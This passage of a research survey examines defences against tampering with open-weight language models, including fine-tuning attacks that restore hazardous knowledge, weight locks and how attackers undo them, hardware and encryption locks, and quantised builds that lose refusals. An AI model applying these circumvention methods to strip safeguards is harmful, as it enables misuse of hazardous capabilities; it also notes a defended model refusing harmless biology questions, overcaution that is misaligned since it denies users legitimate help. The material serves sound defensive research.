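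They then fine-tuned the TAR model only on the ordinary text on which the method was designed to preserve performance. Its accuracy on hazardous biology largely returned, although nothing in that text should have taught the subject, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. RepNoise failed in the same way. Training on 100 harmless examples brought back much of the model's ability to answer harmful questions. Both methods had therefore blocked access to harmful information without removing it, even though their inventors spoke of unlearning or removal.

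Some of this did not show up in the multiple-choice test. Qi and colleagues found that the first TAR model Tamirisa and colleagues released scored about 25 per cent on the questions in the standard format, but over 45 per cent when they asked the same questions as chat messages and read the full replies. The corrected model no longer had this weakness, but it treated harmless biology questions as dangerous. It also complied with some harmful requests on other subjects that the original Llama model would have refused.

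Qi and colleagues compare such defences to safes rather than dismissing them as worthless. A TL-15 rating certifies that an expert with a limited set of common tools needs at least 15 minutes to break into a safe. A developer could similarly state which kinds of tampering a model resists, and for how long. For the published version of TAR, the rating might be "500 steps of most kinds of full fine-tuning, but not LoRA". That is close to the several hundred steps that Casper and colleagues report, in their review of March 2026, for the best defences under outside attack. They add that models with defences that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency.

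### TamperBench

Qi and colleagues had shown that small changes to an attack can decide whether it succeeds. TamperBench, the comparison of 21 models under nine kinds of tampering, therefore searches for the best version of each attack. For each pairing of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues had a program try 40 versions (7,560 runs in total) and kept the most harmful result in which the model's MMLU-Pro score fell by no more than 10 per cent. With this method, every model had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74.

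Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, released by the developers of those defences. One used circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's activations on harmful requests. TAR was the only one of the five to lower the worst case noticeably, from the ordinary model's 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, TAR reduced the MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to 0.18. About 8 points of this loss came from answers that were not in the required format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

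The damage makes the comparison harder to interpret. The 10 per cent limit is relative to each model's own starting score, so a successful attack had to leave the ordinary Llama with at least 0.405 but the TAR version with only about 0.16. The StrongREJECT score also falls when answers are vague or unconvincing, as a damaged model's often are. Some of the 0.12 may therefore reflect lost capability rather than a more durable refusal.

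Another defence, CRL, barely reduced the model's general ability. It reduced the harm done by fine-tuning on harmless data, lowering the average StrongREJECT score from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average for malicious attacks stayed at 0.85. CRL could still be useful to a company that worries about accidentally weakening a model's refusals.

Ordinary post-training did not consistently protect models either. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 after malicious attacks, while its pretrained-only version averaged 0.84. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained models scored higher than the pretrained-only ones, apparently because they wrote better answers once they had stopped refusing.

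Larger models were no more resistant to attack. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, so Hossain and colleagues ran shorter searches on two larger ones. Under a LoRA attack, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version. They also tested Qwen3-32B under a second kind of attack, where it scored 0.88, compared with 0.89 for Qwen3-8B.

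Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences from their published descriptions and added each to three models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The results were mostly poor:

- Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left the average score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's, on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.
- CTRL and T-Vaccine ruined the two Llama models, whose MMLU-Pro scores fell from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09. Malicious fine-tuning still produced averages of 0.70 or more.
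- TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and did nothing for the other two models.

Hossain and colleagues also tested a much weaker attack, because developers of defences might object that they never claimed to stop attacks this strong. The weaker attack lasted a few dozen steps, and nearly all its training data was harmless. They tuned the defences to it by searching for the versions of Booster and TAR that worked best against it. Booster simulates a single step of harmful training and looks for weights that such a step affects little. Without a defence, Qwen3-8B and the pretrained Llama-3-8B both scored 0.56 after the weak attack. With Booster, Qwen3-8B scored only 0.07 and Llama-3-8B scored 0.41. A version of TAR cut the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After the full-strength LoRA attack, models with these same defences all scored 0.82 or higher.

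The success with Qwen3-8B is therefore narrow. It could matter for a company that fine-tunes models for customers, because the company can limit how long training runs and screen out most of the harmful data. Someone with a private copy of the weights can train for as long as they like, on any data they choose.

### When a broken model counts as a safe one

A second comparison ranks TAR last. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, fine-tuned 11 models to bring out hazardous biological knowledge and tested them every 100 steps, up to 500. They wanted to give credit to a defence that holds for 400 steps before failing, which a single test at the end would miss. At each point they calculated

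score = safety × capability

where safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. A model with a safety of 0.9 and a capability of 0.15 scores only 0.135, while one with 0.6 and 0.55 scores 0.33. The final result is the average over the whole attack.

TAR scored 0.145. An ordinary Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights scored 0.316, and a Llama 3 model defended with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during safety training, scored 0.321. TAR's average safety was very high, at 0.917, but its average capability was 0.144.

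An average safety of 0.917 means that the model answered about 8 per cent of the biology questions correctly, when blind guessing would get 25 per cent right. The average capability of 0.144 is similarly low for multiple-choice tests. The model probably failed to give a valid answer much of the time. If so, the safety score is weak evidence about its knowledge of biology. Dahlgren and Muhamed used only 100 questions from each test, but their overall results agree with TamperBench's.

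Hossain and colleagues multiply safety by capability, so their score counts a model that becomes useless under attack as a failure. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that a developer need not care whether a model remains useful to an attacker, and on that view a defence that causes this collapse has worked. But Hossain and colleagues found most of the damage in the TAR model as released, where it affects every user, which weakens that argument.

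### Longer rehearsals

One reply to these results is that defenders can repair weaknesses as people discover them. An early version of TAR failed against attacks that began with ordinary text and then moved on to hazardous material, which raised accuracy on the biology questions to 58.7 per cent. Tamirisa and colleagues added a short attack of this kind to the rehearsals, and the figure fell to 29.7 per cent, even though the test attacks were much longer than the rehearsed one. The average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9 to 35.2 per cent. This is good evidence that rehearsal works for the attacks a developer thinks of. But *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that defences built against fine-tuning can also fail against changes that need no training.

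The other reply is that the simulated attacks used in training have been too short and too few. Casper and colleagues suggest that more varied attacks, or much longer training against them, might give broader protection, although they also say that possibly no method applied after pretraining can deeply remove some kinds of knowledge. The obstacle is the compute required. TAR runs a new 64-step attack for each of its 750 updates, or 48,000 attack steps in total, and longer attacks would multiply that figure.

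*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a paper from June, introduces a cheaper procedure called PATCHER. It simulates an attack of 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, which the paper calls the attack vector, δ. It then trains the model for 1,000 steps to refuse harmful requests both with and without this change:

L(θ) = α × loss(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × loss(θ)

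The loss is the prediction error on safe answers. If it is 0.2 for the current model and 1.4 with the attack vector added, then with α = 0.5 the total is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, and most of the room for improvement is in the attacked model. After 1,000 steps, PATCHER simulates a new attack on the improved model. It does this 15 times, for a total of 4,500 steps of simulated attack and 15,000 steps of defence. The procedure takes about 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times if the attack and the defence run in parallel on separate machines.

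The PATCHER team tested it mainly on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that they first taught to follow instructions and then to refuse. They attacked each defended model with 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples. The harmful examples came from the same collection as those in PATCHER's rehearsals, or from one of two other collections. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests from one standard test that each model answered after the attack.

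| Defence | Same collection | Second collection | Third collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| Vaccine | 72.6 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 68.2 | 77.7 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 37.1 | 71.4 |

PATCHER did far better than anything else in the comparison when the attack used familiar data, but it barely improved on ordinary safety training when the attack used the third collection. This matters because real attackers choose their own data. On two other sets of harmful requests, PATCHER's advantage against the third collection was somewhat larger, but still smaller than against familiar data. Its protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew.

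Longer rehearsals helped up to a point. With simulated attacks of 50 steps, PATCHER gave little protection. It improved rapidly as the team lengthened them to 300, and only slowly after that. The paper offers a mathematical explanation for the improvement. When the real attack has T_test steps and the simulated one has T_train, the error in the defender's corrections stays below a bound of roughly

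η × [M₁ × T_test + M₂ × G × (T_test − T_train)]

where η is the size of each training step and M₁, M₂ and G are constants that depend on the model and the data. The bound shrinks as the simulated attack approaches the length of the real one. In an attack of 2,000 steps, however, going from 50 rehearsed steps to 300 reduces the difference only from 1,950 to 1,700, or by 13 per cent, and leaves the first term unchanged. The formula accounts for the direction of the effect but not for its size. It also assumes that the defender rehearses with the attacker's own data, which may be why the gains tail off in practice.

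Reusing the attack vector also weakens the defence. When the team simulated a new attack every 200 steps of defence instead of every 1,000, the share of harmful answers fell from 18.2 to 8.8 per cent, so a developer who paid for more computing could get better results than those in the table.

TAR's poor result in the table is hard to interpret. It did much worse there than ordinary safety training, whereas its inventors and Hossain and colleagues both found a small benefit for refusals on a larger model. The PATCHER team ran TAR themselves, on a model it was not designed for, and Qi and colleagues had already found that results in this field can change with the training software or the order of the examples. PATCHER's own figures call for the same caution, because its inventors produced them and chose the attacks.

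## Locks on the weights: slowed training, approved hardware and encryption

Part of TAR's protection came from an instability that wrecked the model when someone tried to fine-tune it. Several researchers have since tried to produce that effect deliberately by changing the form of the weights without changing the model's answers. Other proposals tie a model to approved chips, encrypt it, or keep some of its layers on the developer's server. These locks do not depend on what the model has learned to say, so they come closer than refusal training to a hard-coded gate.

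### Why curvature limits the training step

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and its loss is

loss = ½ × c × w²

The best value of w is 0. The number c is the curvature, which sets how quickly the slope gets steeper away from that value. At any point the slope is c × w, and each training step moves the weight against the slope by an amount that depends on the step size η, also called the learning rate:

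new w = w − η × c × w = (1 − ηc) × w

The table shows what happens to a weight that starts at 10.

| Curvature | Step size | After one step | After two steps | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 0.5 | −490 | 24,010 | −1,176,490 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 9.80 | 9.70 |

With a curvature of 100, a step size of 0.5 overshoots by more each time. Training settles only if the step size is below 2/c, which is 0.02 here, and it works best at 1/c. High curvature is harmless in a model with one weight, because a step size of 1/c takes that weight to its best value in one step. But a real model has billions of weights, and in the simplest kind of training they all share one step size. If one weight has a curvature of 100 and another a curvature of 1, the first needs a step size of about 0.01. At that step size, the second takes 69 steps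 to get halfway to its best value, instead of the single step it would take at 0.5.

### A lock made of curvature

In *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues proposed using this effect to lock a model against all further training. They compared the lock to digital rights management, the copy protection that anti-circumvention laws forbid people to break. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) worked out the theory and tested a version called SpecDef on models with up to 20 billion weights.

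SpecDef makes some of a model's weights much larger and adds others that cancel the increase. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by 3. The developer could replace that weight with two in a row, 3,000 and 0.001, without changing the output. Adding 0.001 to the second weight would then double the output. If the loss is half the squared error and the input is 1, the curvature for that weight is 3,000², or 9 million, and the step size has to stay below about 0.0000002. Rosati and colleagues report that many language models learn nothing at step sizes below 0.000001.

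In a real model, a layer's weights stretch the activations by different amounts in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the 25 largest stretches in each of a few layers, then adds an extra layer after each of those layers to shrink the result back. The researchers applied it to five layers of a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been trained to unlearn hazardous biology. Without the lock, between 20 and 120 steps of fine-tuning raised the model's score on the subject above 60 per cent. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run at all five learning rates broke the model within an average of 13 steps, and its score stayed around 20 per cent. They counted a model as broken once its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had doubled. Ten earlier defences, including TAR, each failed at some learning rate.

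The lock barely affects people who only run the model. Even with a multiplier of a billion, scores on four general tests changed by no more than one point. Locking ten layers of the 20-billion-weight model took less than 15 seconds.

However, a weak lock can be worse than none. On the larger model, a multiplier of 10,000 broke every run, but with a multiplier of 1,000, fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate reached its target in about 16 steps, compared with 580 for the unlocked model. Steeper slopes produce larger corrections, which speed up training until they become large enough to break it. An attacker whose copy is ruined can also try again from the original download.

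SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, so a hospital could not adapt a locked model to its discharge letters. Simple quantisation also destroys a locked model. If a group of weights contains a weight of 3,000, the four-bit scale is 3,000 / 8 = 375, and every weight in the group with a magnitude below about 187 rounds to 0. People who need a four-bit copy to fit the model on a laptop could not run it there.

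### What the theory proves

For the fastest standard training method that uses only slopes, the number of steps that guarantees an error below ε is

steps ≥ √(2 × L × D² / ε) − 1

where L is the largest curvature and D is the distance from the starting weights to the solution. The formula applies to smooth, bowl-shaped losses. With L = 2, D = 1 and ε = 0.01, it gives √400 − 1 = 19 steps. With L = 20,000, it gives 1,999. Rosati and colleagues prove that a large enough stretch in one layer's weights forces L up, so a developer can in principle slow ordinary training as much as they like. Methods that take account of curvature do not escape either. The most successful of the three they tested, Muon, still broke the model at a multiplier of 100,000.

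These results assume that the person doing the fine-tuning does not try to undo the lock. The same paper proves that an informed attacker can restore fast training by enlarging the model, and that the extra size grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the multiplier. In a test on a model with 360 million weights, undoing a multiplier of 100,000 took about four times as many weights as the locked model had, and undoing a multiplier of 10 million took about ten times as many. Making the multiplier a hundred times larger therefore meant the attacker needed a model only about two and a half times as large. At the higher multiplier, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, and the memory needed rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, which an ordinary gaming computer can supply.

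A further theorem extends this limit beyond SpecDef. Under standard assumptions about how networks are built, a defender can raise curvature without bound only by changing the weight matrices, and an attacker can always reverse that change. Rosati and colleagues therefore distinguish safety, by which they mean preventing accidents, from security against deliberate attackers. They think curvature is useful for safety but rule it out as a way to guarantee security.

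### Making each training step expensive

Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, assume that the attacker knows exactly how the lock works. An attacker who sees 3,000 next to 0.001 can multiply them to undo the distortion. Training the model into a state that resists training could hide the distortion better, but the defender has to find that state with the same kind of training it is supposed to defeat. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, none of their attempts produced a large distortion while preserving the network's behaviour, even though such solutions exist.

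They define a lock by how much it multiplies the attacker's costs. A lock of strength κ satisfies

cost of adapting the locked model ≥ κ × cost of adapting the original

for any task and any target performance, with cost measured in hours of graphics-card time. If the attacker has to search for a learning rate that works, the failed attempts count too.

DLR-Lock exploits the fact that training has to keep each layer's activations, or compute them again, to work out how each weight should change. A program that only runs the model can discard them as soon as the next layer has used them. DLR-Lock replaces every MLP with a chain of about 140 to 150 very thin layers. The chain has roughly as many weights as the MLP and imitates its output. If each of 144 layers stores 1,024 numbers per token, the chain stores about 147,000, while an ordinary MLP with 3,072 inner units stores a few times 3,072.

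An attacker can save memory by recomputing activations, which adds about a third to the arithmetic. The locked model also learns more slowly. On a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, the unlocked version needed 4.8 times fewer tokens to match the locked version's best result, so the lock multiplied the computation by at least 4.8 × 4/3 = 6.4. At 1.7 billion weights, the factor was 13.3. The measured times differed by much more, 109-fold and 189-fold, but Sakamoto and colleagues treat these as upper limits because they include inefficiencies that better software would remove.

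The method makes the model less capable. At 8 billion weights, the MMLU score fell from 73.0 to 58.1. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute this mostly to too little training of the replacement layers, and at the smallest size, longer training did restore the model's text prediction to its original level. The 8-billion-weight model also took 2.35 times as long to process input passages of 1,024 tokens, but only 1.22 times as long for passages of 32,768.

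Removing refusals is now so cheap that it would still be fairly cheap at 13 times the cost. Lermen and colleagues spent $200 on the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, and would have spent about $2,700. Someone could also convert the thin layers back into ordinary ones, for roughly what the developer spent on locking them, and share the result. Sakamoto and colleagues add that no lock can stop an attacker who can afford to train a comparable model from scratch or from the locked model's answers.

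Neither SpecDef nor DLR-Lock is designed to stop direct editing. Suppressing a refusal direction takes no training, and both locks are meant to preserve what the model computes, which probably includes that direction. They are therefore better suited to stopping a model from relearning something than to protecting its refusals.

### Approved hardware

An attacker can get around slowed training because they have the whole model and the machine it runs on. The remaining proposals withhold something from the user, such as a secret in a chip, an encryption key or some of the layers. Casper and colleagues do not count these as open-weight releases in the traditional sense, because users cannot run the full model independently.

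*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) describes soft and hard ways of tying a model to particular chips. A soft lock makes the model slow or inaccurate on other chips. For one such lock, the researchers trained image classifiers to work in one number format and fail in another. One classifier was right 90 per cent of the time at 16 bits but only 28 per cent after conversion to 8-bit whole numbers. A chip that lacks the approved format can imitate it in software, but this roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion weights. Retraining removed some of the soft locks within about five passes through the data, and in some cases adding random noise to the weights restored much of the accuracy.

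A hard lock scrambles the stored weights with a key derived from the chip's physical behaviour. In Clifford and colleagues' test, a small image classifier scored 95.4 per cent with the right key and 10 per cent, the level of random guessing, with any other. The strength of the lock depends on how hard the key is to guess. One kind of key, which comes from counting the clock cycles a chip takes to do a long series of additions, has at most 20 bits, or 1,048,576 possibilities. At 0.3 seconds per guess for the small classifier, trying them all would take 3.6 days on one processor. Another kind, which comes from the random pattern in a chip's memory when it is switched on, has more than 256 bits, which gives far too many possibilities to try.

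Such a lock would make a stolen or leaked file useless to anyone without the right chip. It would do little to stop the chip's owner, because the machine unscrambles the weights in memory whenever it loads the model. Clifford and colleagues exclude attackers with physical access to approved hardware and say that none of their mechanisms is secure on its own. Stopping the owner would take a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the chip that even its owner cannot inspect. A hardware lock also wouldn't change how the model answers on approved hardware.

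A driver update, a minor revision of the chip or ageing may also change the key and lock out honest users. Casper and colleagues expect that many smaller developers will be unable to use the method because it needs specialised hardware, and they see it as useful for safety only in niche applications.

### Encrypted models

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on numbers it cannot read. For example, someone hides 5 by adding a secret 100 and 3 by adding a secret 200. A helper who sees only 105 and 203 adds them to get 308. The owner of the secrets then subtracts 300 to get 8. Real schemes are far more secure and also allow multiplication, so they can run a whole neural network.

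Casper and colleagues describe how a developer could use encryption to control how a model is used. The developer releases the model in encrypted form, and only the developer can encrypt inputs for it. Users do the heavy computation on their own machines, but they must first send each request to the developer, who can decline to encrypt it. Because the weights are encrypted, users also can't search them for a refusal direction. If the key leaks, all of this protection is lost.

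The main obstacle is speed. Casper and colleagues put the practical limit at tens of millions of weights, citing work on a system called Orion. The largest model that *Orion* (2023) reports running has 139 million weights and finds objects in images. Newer systems have run much larger models. *Cerium* (2025) describes running Llama-3-8B on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens. The first token of the reply took 43 seconds on eight Nvidia B200 chips, compared with 0.02 seconds on one chip without encryption. That is 2,150 times as long on eight times as many chips. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) introduces Themis, which processed an input of the same length on a single older chip, an H100, in what works out at about 366 seconds. In November, *TurboFHE* (2026) reported a speedup of up to 1.24 times over Cerium.

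These systems were built to protect users' text from the company that runs the model. They encrypt the text but not the weights, which stay on the server. A lock on the model would have to encrypt the weights too, which would probably make the model even slower. The 8-billion-weight results therefore show that encrypted computation is possible at this scale, but they do not demonstrate a working lock.

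### Splitting the model

In a split deployment, the user downloads some of a model's layers and the developer keeps the rest on a server. The user's machine runs its layers and sends the activations to the server, which returns the result. The user can't run the whole model without the server, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut off a user's access, much as with a model that runs entirely on the developer's machines.

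The delay is a serious drawback for language models because they use the missing layers to generate every token. If each exchange takes 0.05 seconds, a 500-token answer takes 25 seconds longer. Sending less information or fewer messages would help, but Casper and colleagues list how to do this as an open problem.

A user might also rebuild the missing layers. Each exchange shows the user what goes into the private layers and what comes out, and with enough of these examples the user could train a substitute. Casper and colleagues judge that attackers can easily reconstruct a small private portion of a model. Nobody yet knows how much harder reconstruction becomes as the developer keeps more layers private, or which layers are best to keep. The choice may matter particularly for refusals, because if the refusal signal forms in layers on the user's machine, the user could suppress it before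 the server receives anything.

Casper and colleagues discuss split deployment, hardware locks and encryption as temporary stages on the way to a full release. During these stages, a developer could see how people use the model and improve its safeguards while still being able to withdraw it. The locks no longer apply once the developer publishes the complete, readable weights.

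## An audit of 51 model and format pairs: what quantisation does to refusal

After a developer publishes a model's weights, other people make smaller copies of it. The chat models on laptops and phones are usually four-bit copies, as Kaya (2026) notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, and often a third party has made them with a single command. People who choose such a copy tend to check that it still gives good answers and assume that its refusals are intact. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found that good answers don't justify this assumption, because a few copies kept or improved their quality scores while losing most of their refusals.

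### Six models in up to nine formats

Kadadekar used six open-weight models from four families: Llama 3.2 (one and three billion weights), Qwen2.5 (1.5 and seven billion), Mistral-7B, and Phi-2. Each model had GGUF builds at up to seven levels of precision, from 16 bits per weight down to about two. The digit in a level's name, such as Q5_K_M, is the approximate number of bits per weight. Kadadekar also made four-bit GPTQ builds of all six models and four-bit AWQ builds of five, for a total of 51 pairs of model and format. Six are baselines (the 16-bit original, or the most precise build available), which leaves 45 quantised builds to compare with them.

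Every build received the same 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. The quality prompts covered tasks such as summarising, answering questions and writing code. Kadadekar scored the answers for coherence and used BERTScore and ROUGE-L to compare them with reference answers. BERTScore uses another language model to compare meaning, while ROUGE-L looks for shared words in the same order. The safety prompts included plain and disguised harmful requests, as well as questions that invite common falsehoods or social prejudice. A program counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, and a language model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, judged the same replies separately.

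Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if it meets two conditions:

change in quality ≥ −2 points and change in refusals ≤ −10 points

Suppose a model refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests and has a BERTScore of 80. A quantised build that refuses 75 per cent and scores 79 is a hidden danger, but if its score had dropped to 70 it would not be, because anyone who tested its quality would notice that something had gone wrong.

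### Good answers, few refusals

Nine builds met both conditions, with losses of between 12 and 68 points in refusals. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
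| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

The others were the GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, and the Q3_K_S build of Llama-3.2-1B. Mistral-7B at Q2_K narrowly failed to meet the definition because it lost 2.1 points in quality as well as 11.4 in refusals.

Phi-2 under GPTQ is a particularly good example of the problem. According to Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3*, from Kadadekar's own research programme, it had the best scores of all the AWQ and GPTQ builds on two standard exams. Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate fell by 24.5 points under AWQ and 47.7 under GPTQ, but a quality test would have caught both builds because each also lost about 13 points of BERTScore.

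The GGUF builds did much better. This table gives the largest change in refusals, up or down, that the Gemma judge found in each format.

| Format | Builds | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

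At Q5_K_M and above, refusals barely changed. Kadadekar treats Q5_K_M as the lowest level a cautious user should consider, and still recommends testing it. At Q4_K_M, one build in six failed the audit's combined safety checks. AWQ and GPTQ use roughly as many bits as Q4_K_M, so bit count alone cannot explain their far larger losses.

### Why a quality score does not predict refusals

A quality test could still be useful if refusals always fell along with quality, even at a different rate. Kadadekar calculated the correlation between quality and safety scores across each model's builds. A positive correlation means that builds with worse answers also tended to be less safe. All 36 pairings of a quality score with a safety score had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. For example, BERTScore and refusals rose and fell together in three models and moved in opposite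 directions in the other three.

The correlation's sign can change because models deteriorate in different ways. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026), an earlier report from the same programme, gives a correlation of +0.994 for Llama-3.2-1B, which lost quality and refusals together. For Llama-3.2-3B it gives −0.829, because the worse builds refused more, including requests they should have answered. A five-point loss of quality alone therefore doesn't show whether a build has become more or less willing to help with something dangerous. Pooling the models obscures both trends, because they partly cancel out.

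The figure of 36 out of 36 is less striking than it looks, however. Suppose quality and safety were completely unrelated, so that each correlation was equally likely to be positive or negative. The chance that all six models would agree on the sign is

2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32

so about 35 of the 36 pairings would split anyway. The result counts against any dependable link between quality and safety, but it does not establish that the opposite trends in individual models are real. Each correlation also rests on a handful of builds. Kadadekar puts more weight on the hidden dangers themselves, and rightly so.

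Testing refusals directly takes little compute. The safety prompts took about 35 hours of GPU time for all 51 pairs, or about 41 minutes per pair, slightly less than the quality prompts. The Gemma judge added about 18 minutes per pair.

### The refusal direction survives

AWQ and GPTQ quantisation barely changed the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described, even in builds that had lost most of their refusals. Kadadekar compared the direction in these builds with the direction in the unquantised models and found a cosine similarity above 0.97 in every build. Kaya cites a 2025 study by Chhabra and Khalili that found similarities above 0.99 under AWQ and eight-bit quantisation.

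Refusals can disappear while the direction stays the same because the direction is the difference between the average for harmful requests and the average for harmless ones. Suppose two harmful requests lie at positions 6.4 and 6.0 along it and two harmless ones at 1.4 and 1.0, and the model refuses anything above 4. If rounding lowers every position by 3, the harmful requests move to 3.4 and 3.0, and the model answers both. The gap between the two averages is still 5, so the calculated direction is identical.

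Kaya found shifts of this kind, but they did not predict behaviour well. A four-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to continue a harmful answer that someone had started for it, and its activations moved along the direction as expected. Several other builds of the same model shifted nearly as far without becoming more compliant, and across 15 builds the relationship was not statistically significant.

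Kadadekar tried three more internal measurements. Two of them, the model's uncertainty about the first token of its reply and the change in its confidence, did not distinguish the hidden-danger builds from the others. The third was quantisation error in the five per cent of neurons in each layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. The error was 1.39 times as large in these neurons as in the rest, which may help explain why refusals suffer when other abilities do not. But the ratio was about the same in builds that still refused, so it cannot identify the hidden-danger builds.

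The surviving direction suggests that these builds can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones but answer the harmful ones anyway. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) point out that a reply alone does not show whether a model failed to recognise the danger or recognised it and complied. They propose reading the model's internal state just before the reply begins.

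### A screen based on how refusals begin

The wording of a build's refusals turned out to be more informative than its activations. Chat models tend to open their refusals with the same few words, as Qi and colleagues also found. Builds that refused less often used more varied openings, and the refusals they did write were longer. Kadadekar combined four such changes into a Refusal Template Stability Index:

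index = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

The φs are the changes in the share of the most common opening, the proportion of distinct openings, the evenness of their distribution and the average length of a refusal, each scaled from 0 for the smallest change in the audit to 1 for the largest. The weights, w, are larger for changes that correlated more strongly with lost refusals. In the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, the share of the most common opening fell by 33.5 points and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. The build's index was 0.43, and Kadadekar classes 0.40 or above as high risk.

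Of the 45 quantised builds, 23 had an index below 0.10, which Kadadekar counts as low risk. All nine hidden dangers and the near miss were among the other 22. But Kadadekar used these same builds to choose the features, the weights and the cut-offs. Refitting the weights with one build left out at a time gave the same result, although the features and cut-offs stayed fixed. With only ten dangerous builds, catching all of them is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72 per cent. One of the index's four measurements, the proportion of distinct openings, would have caught nine of the ten by itself.

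The index also saves less work than it might seem to, because calculating it requires the build's replies to harmful requests, and someone who has those can count the refusals directly. It doesn't work if a model never refuses, because there are no refusal openings to compare. When Kadadekar applied the index to published replies from two different models, one of which had refused nothing, the formula gave 0, or "low risk", so Kadadekar recorded the case as having insufficient data.

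### How reliable the figures are

To check Gemma's labels, Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, relabel 11,470 of the replies. The two models agreed on 89.9 per cent of these replies, including 91.1 per cent of those to plain harmful requests but only 73.8 per cent of those to questions about common falsehoods. Claude was stricter about harmful content that came with a disclaimer. Kadadekar reports that none of the ten dangerous cases changed category. This is reassuring, but the two models may make the same mistakes, and no person labelled the replies.

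The phrase search is a bigger worry, because the largest reported losses rely on it. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 134 v3* puts the loss for Llama-3.2-1B under GPTQ at 68 points by phrase search and 44 by the judge. Searching for set phrases misses refusals with unfamiliar wording, and the damaged builds are the ones whose wording changed. The Banterhearts Research Lab report describes a related experiment on how servers batch requests, in which one person checked 63 replies whose safety label had apparently changed. Only 17 changes were genuine, and the rest were rephrased refusals.

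A loss of 44 points is still a collapse, but the choice of measure matters for milder cases. The judge found no change above 8.2 points in any Q3_K_S build, so Llama-3.2-1B at that level meets the 10-point condition only when refusals are counted by phrase search. For Mistral-7B at Q4_K_M, the two measures of refusal differ by 65 points, so small changes in any of that model's builds are hard to trust. The published losses are all multiples of 1/220, so they apparently come from 220 prompts. If so, Mistral-7B under GPTQ lost 27 refusals, and the 10-point condition requires 22. It would no longer qualify if six replies were classified differently.

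Among the worst builds, Llama-3.2-1B's BERTScore rose by eight points, which rounding the weights should not cause. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in Ollama and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in other software. Programs can differ in how they present a conversation to a model, which can affect the style of its answers and how often it refuses. Some of the gap between GGUF and the other formats may therefore come from the software rather than the rounding.

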